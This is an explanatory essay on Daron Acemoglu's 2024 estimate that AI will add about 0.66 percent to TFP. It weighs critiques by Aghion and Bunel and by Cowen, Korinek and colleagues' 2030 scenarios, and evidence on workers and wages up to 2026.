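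### How much AI saves

The 27 percent saving is the average of results from two studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, both at MIT, gave about 450 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails. The half who could use ChatGPT finished in 40 percent less time and did better work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour.

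The 14 percent figure measures the increase in problems solved per hour, which means agents spend about 12 percent less time on each problem. Using 12 percent lowers the average time saving from 27 to 26 percent, which hardly affects the result.

The choice of studies to average matters more. Aghion and Bunel add an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task 55.8 percent faster. They also use 25 percent for customer support instead of 14, because the agents' gains grew over the first few months. The three studies then average 40 percent.

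Acemoglu left out the programming experiment because its task was narrow. That seems fair, since the participants all wrote the same small web server from scratch, while much of a programmer's job is changing large systems that other people wrote. Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on customer support, because a ten-year forecast should use the gain that workers reach after some practice. Using 25 percent for customer support and leaving out the programming study gives an average saving of 32.5 percent and a TFP gain of 0.8 percent.

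The two halves of Acemoglu's calculation are also hard to reconcile. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed only if AI would at least halve the time it takes, yet Acemoglu applies a saving of 27 percent to exposed tasks. If the ratings are right, the saving should be 50 percent or more, and the TFP gain at least 1.2 percent. If the experiments are the better guide, fewer tasks are exposed than the raters judged. The customer-support result suggests that the raters sometimes overestimated exposure, because answering written questions is work that language models should do very well.

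All these savings apply only to labour, but tasks also use equipment, buildings and software. Acemoglu therefore multiplies them by labour's share of costs, which turns a 27 percent saving on labour into a 14.4 percent saving on total costs. Aghion and Bunel had no better figure for this share and kept the 57 percent from his draft.

### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks that 0.66 percent is still too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn. He calls a task easy to learn if success is easy to measure and there is a simple way to achieve it. Boiling an egg is easy to learn because a few instructions are enough and the cook soon sees whether they worked. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn because the cause may depend on the patient's history in many ways, and the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was right. An AI system then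 has to learn mainly by copying doctors' decisions, so it can't easily do much better than they do.

Acemoglu therefore assumes smaller savings on hard tasks, which lowers the TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.53 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. For example, if a quarter of the affected work were hard and AI saved a quarter as much on it as on easy work, the average saving would fall to about 81 percent of its earlier level and the TFP gain to about 0.54 percent.

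Protein folding, which Acemoglu discusses in the paper, fits the split badly. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and no simple rule predicts the shape from the chain. But success is easy to measure, because laboratories have worked out the shapes of many proteins and researchers can compare predictions with them. AI became extremely good at this task, which suggests that a clear measure of success and plenty of examples matter more than a simple rule. Some work that looks hard could become much easier for AI if people recorded the results better. Hospitals, for example, could track which diagnoses of a cough turned out to be correct.

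This weakens the case for the lower figure, but dropping the adjustment only raises the estimate back to 0.66 percent. The choice of exposure figure has a larger effect and can triple the estimate.

### From productivity to GDP

GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital. If capital grows at the same rate as GDP, the increase in GDP is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of national income. With a labour share of 57 percent, TFP gains of 0.53 and 0.66 percent become GDP gains of 0.93 and 1.16 percent.

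Acemoglu gives this range for ten years and allows for up to 1.56 percent if AI sets off a larger investment boom. Walsh reports a higher maximum of about 1.8 percent, from the April draft. Even 1.8 percent is only about a quarter of the 7 percent that Goldman Sachs forecast for the world. Consumers also gain less than the full increase in GDP, since people have to give up some consumption to pay for the new equipment.

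### Is 0.66 percent an upper bound?

Acemoglu calls his numbers speculative but presents 0.66 percent as the most that AI is likely to add. Besides the hard tasks, he gives two reasons why the true figure could be lower. One, reported by Walsh, is that firms have to spend time and money reorganising before AI is much use to them. The other is that investment in AI is concentrated in large companies, while small and medium-sized firms do many of the tasks that it could improve.

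These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but they do not make 0.66 percent an upper bound. It would be one only if each input were near the top of its plausible range, and the two that matter most are near the bottom. If half of all work is exposed to AI and AI is cost-effective for half of that, the formula gives 3.6 percent, even with Acemoglu's own figures for the cost saving. His estimate is better understood as what AI would add if it stayed about as capable and as expensive as it was when he wrote.

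Aghion and Bunel are more open about the uncertainty. Based on the studies they consider plausible, AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They also compare AI with earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and growth in the United States rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with the spread of computers and the internet. A similar increase from AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. But this comparison depends on AI being as important as electricity or computers, which Acemoglu doubts.

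Acemoglu says two changes would raise his estimate considerably. One is AI that makes new discoveries, such as drugs or materials, which the formula does not cover. The other is AI affecting a larger share of tasks within ten years, and his figure for that share is his weakest input.

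## What the estimate leaves out, and the evidence since 2024

The 0.66 percent estimate covers only savings on work that people already do. In the 2024 paper, Acemoglu names four ways AI could raise productivity but counts only two of them.

| Channel | Example | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Software writes routine summaries that clerks used to write | Yes |
| Help with existing tasks | An assistant suggests replies to a support agent | Yes |
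| Better performance in tasks already automated | A bank's software catches more card fraud | No |
| New tasks | Technicians take on diagnostic work that did not exist before | No |

Acemoglu leaves out improvements in tasks that are already automated because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. That is true of a chatbot, but the same kind of neural network also helps to control robots and detect fraud. If tasks already done by machines made up 10 percent of GDP and AI made them 7 percent cheaper, Acemoglu's formula would add 0.7 percent to total factor productivity (TFP), more than his whole estimate.

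Acemoglu gives three reasons for leaving new tasks out of his estimate. First, they are hard to measure, and the exposure data do not cover them. Second, the industry is focusing on automation and online advertising instead. Third, good new tasks may not appear without new policies and institutions.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, objected on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the estimate is small because Acemoglu assumes AI will not do new things. Cowen thinks much of the benefit will come from new goods, such as the chatbot characters people already talk to for fun. He also expects AI to drive the least productive firms out of business, as international trade does, which would raise average productivity even if no surviving firm improved.

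Cowen is right about new tasks, and Acemoglu's own research supports him. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu said that 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do now is related to new tasks created since the Second World War. Spread over eight decades, that is roughly 6 percent of work per decade from all technologies together. In the 2024 estimate, AI affects 4.6 percent of GDP in ten years, so it would not have to create many new tasks to change the result noticeably.

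The omission also makes Acemoglu's productivity forecast depend on his view that companies are developing the wrong kind of AI. If the AI they develop turns out to create many new tasks for people, both the forecast and that view will have been wrong.

Cowen's other points are weaker as criticisms of a GDP forecast. GDP leaves out much of the pleasure people get from a free or cheap chatbot, so that pleasure could be large without making the forecast wrong. AI could either hurt or help weak firms. In the customer-support study that Acemoglu used, the least experienced agents gained the most from AI, and cheap AI might similarly help struggling firms survive.

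### AI and scientific discovery

Acemoglu also left out faster scientific progress because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. In mathematics, they took about two years. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, OpenAI released an AI solution to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The solution is an algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics that airlines and delivery companies use to allocate crews and trucks. The number of arithmetic steps it needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have.

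These are major discoveries, but neither will necessarily raise output soon. The Erdős result has no obvious commercial use. Companies already solve most of their linear programmes quickly with older methods, so a better theoretical guarantee may save them little.

Other sciences face a further delay, because somebody has to test the ideas. A drug that AI helps to find this year still needs years of trials. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

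Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. Even in their most extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by that year. The model assumes that AI can automate thinking but not laboratory work, so laboratory work limits how much AI can speed up research. The researchers call the result a probable lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways in which research and automation could speed each other up.

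Acemoglu was therefore wrong to expect so little discovery, but he may still be right that it will add little to GDP by the mid-2030s. Cowen replies that a ten-year forecast is misleading if the gains arrive between years ten and fifteen. He also asks where science ends and ordinary productivity begins, since better software engineering could count as either. Software reaches users without clinical trials, so it is where AI research is most likely to affect output within the decade.

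### Wages, inequality and capital

Acemoglu expects AI to widen inequality less than earlier automation did, because it affects different groups of workers more evenly. Robots and office software mostly took over routine work done by people without degrees, while AI can also do some of the work of lawyers and programmers. But he finds no evidence that AI will reduce wage inequality. He also predicts a wider gap between capital and labour income, with capital's share rising by about 0.31 percentage points over ten years.

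This change is small, equivalent to about half a percent of total pay, or what American workers lost every eighteen months between 1987 and 2017 as displacement outpaced new tasks. The paper's distributional and productivity forecasts are both modest because both are based on AI affecting only a small part of the economy.

Hopes that AI will reduce inequality rest largely on experiments in which the weakest workers improved most. Acemoglu shows that AI can raise these workers' productivity and still increase inequality. Suppose AI lets insurance clerks process twice as many claims an hour, which halves the cost of processing a claim. If insurers then want 40 percent more claims processed, they need 30 percent fewer clerks. The clerks who lose their jobs look for other low-paid work and push down wages there, while the extra claims create more work for the specialists who settle difficult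 ones. New tasks for the clerks could prevent this. So could a larger rise in demand, since insurers that wanted three times as many claims processed would hire more clerks.

On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen challenged Acemoglu's claim that automation lowers the labour share. He said that, counting pay in stock, the American share had only fallen from 62 to 60 percent, "hardly a tragedy". He also cited a study of France up to 2019 that found automation had not lowered the labour share. Acemoglu had not seen it, but said that dozens of papers on individual firms and industries do find a fall, and that national figures are harder to interpret because business also moves between firms. A stable national labour share is compatible with Acemoglu's theory if new tasks or growing labour-intensive firms offset automation, but it would also mean that the harm he worries about had not reached workers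 as a whole.

Korinek and colleagues show that who gets the productivity gain depends on the time horizon. In standard models, firms can eventually build as many machines as they like, so the rate of profit on capital goes back to normal and workers get the whole gain. Over a few years, machines are scarcer and their owners keep much of it.

In their extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total pay would therefore be almost the same as without AI, and nearly all the extra income would go to owners of capital. Wages would be 11.5 percent lower than without AI in cognitive jobs but 34 percent higher in other jobs, such as construction. A productivity gain this large would refute Acemoglu's forecast but bear out his warning that gains do not spread by themselves.

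### When GDP rises and welfare falls

Acemoglu adds that some new tasks may be harmful, such as designing more addictive feeds or more manipulative advertising. Users or advertisers pay for these products, so they count towards GDP even if they make society worse off.

His numerical example relies on a study of American students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. The students wanted about $53 on average to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. But they would have paid about $19 for everyone to leave, including themselves. Many used the platforms partly because they did not want to be the only one missing out. The $19 harm is about 36 percent of the $53 in value that each user seems to get. If AI products of this kind added 2 percent to GDP, welfare would fall by 36 percent of that, or 0.72 percent.

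The example shows that GDP can mislead but is poor evidence about AI. The 2 percent is an assumption, and Cowen doubts that the social-media trap applies to most AI products. Few people wish image generators did not exist but use them only because their friends do. The paper also gives no empirical reason to expect harmful new tasks to outnumber useful ones. Because Acemoglu leaves the 0.72 percent out of his main estimate, the example serves as a warning about what to measure, not as a forecast.

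### Forecasts to 2030 and beyond

Korinek and colleagues built their three scenarios from a task model much like Acemoglu's, but with different assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it saves. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Comparable forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Acemoglu |
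| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Aghion and Bunel; banks and consultancies in 2023 |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Scenarios in which AI can do nearly all human work |

Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, the closest to Acemoglu's estimate, reaches 1.6 percent by 2030, while he expected a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over a full ten years. They describe it as only slightly above his estimate, but the gain comes a good deal faster. Their model also leaves out advances in robotics and better performance in tasks that machines already did before 2024, which they call a potentially important source of growth.

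The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, has an estimate closer to Acemoglu's. It expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or roughly 1 percent over a decade. The public expects more. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will save. When they put the median answers into the model, it produced GDP about 8 percent higher by 2030. The survey is a useful measure of expectations, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how quickly companies change.

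Karger and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how fast AI will progress. More capable models alone are therefore unlikely to settle the argument, because two people can agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about how many firms will have reorganised around it.

### What the data can show so far

National productivity statistics cannot confirm Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because American productivity growth often changes by a whole point from one year to the next. A year of strong growth would not prove him wrong either, since growth also depends on the business cycle and on other investment. Building data centres, for example, adds to GDP before anyone uses them to produce anything.

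The statistics are better at ruling out very large effects, but only after the date when those effects were expected. Almost all the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios comes after 2027. The lack of a clear AI boom by late 2026 is therefore evidence against forecasts of a boom by then, but it barely helps to choose between a gain of 1.6 percent and one of 8.3 percent by 2030.

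Surveys of workers suggest larger savings than Acemoglu assumed. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that American workers who used generative AI in late 2024 reported saving 5.4 percent of their working hours, or 1.4 percent of the hours of all workers, users and non-users together. Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of about 1.2 percent of labour after ten years (27 percent of the time spent on 4.6 percent of work). By the workers' own account, AI was already saving more than that two years after ChatGPT appeared. But people may misjudge the time they save, and an hour saved adds to output only if they use it to produce something.

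Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official data. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed measurably. The study is strong evidence against large early effects on existing employees in Denmark, but it covers only the first two years of chatbots, before AI agents could carry out long tasks with little supervision.

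The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Using records from a large American payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The drop was concentrated where companies used AI to automate work rather than to assist people, which fits the task model well.

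However, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back at about the same time, as interest rates rose. The study tries to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, but a firm can cut junior programmers for reasons that do not affect its junior accountants. A fall in hiring among the young also does not show that total employment fell. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the whole labour market as "relatively muted" so far. They note that AI's effects may stay small or may have only just begun.

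### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu set out his current view in "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", an essay in *People & Technology* (2026), the first issue of Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review. In the Chinese translation on Huxiu, he says that two years earlier he had expected AI to replace no more than 5 percent of the work people do within ten years and to raise GDP by about 1.5 percent. The 5 percent figure is roughly the 4.6 percent from his 2024 calculation.

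Acemoglu now says that models have improved much faster than he and many others expected, but he still sees few applications that companies can easily adopt to transform production. He compares AI with electricity, which reached only about half of factories and homes by the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations opened in New York and London.

He also draws on his own experience with speech recognition. He started using the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997, after an injury left him unable to type, and found it nearly 95 percent accurate. He expected rapid improvement, but the program passed through several owners who went bankrupt or turned their attention to hospitals and businesses. By his account, dictation on a personal computer is only slightly better today than in 2000. The remaining errors matter because one wrong word can reverse the meaning of an email.

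Electricity is a stronger comparison than Dragon, since manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to make good use of it and many firms will have to reorganise for AI. Dragon's decline is better evidence of bad management at a few companies than of how technology spreads. The AI market has several large competitors, and customers unhappy with one model can switch to another.

In a July 2026 interview for a Washington Post newsletter (Guggenheim 2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning*), Acemoglu went further than in the essay. He said that AI will "definitely" be able to do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. Replacing 4.6 percent with 10 percent in his formula, and leaving the cost saving unchanged, raises the TFP gain from 0.66 to about 1.4 percent. The 4.6 and 10 percent figures are not quite comparable, because the first describes what firms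 will find profitable to do with AI and the second describes what AI will be able to do. Even so, Acemoglu has clearly moved towards his critics' position.

That month he also signed a statement, with more than 200 other economists and AI researchers, that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. This does not contradict his forecast, because the statement describes only a possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI will do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that he still finds this unrealistic.

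According to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu thinks that automation could bring huge productivity gains only with something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. His forecast therefore depends on how far AI will advance as well as how slowly companies will adopt it. His case for slow adoption has good historical support, but his judgement of how far AI will advance is less reliable, since he says the past year's progress surprised him.
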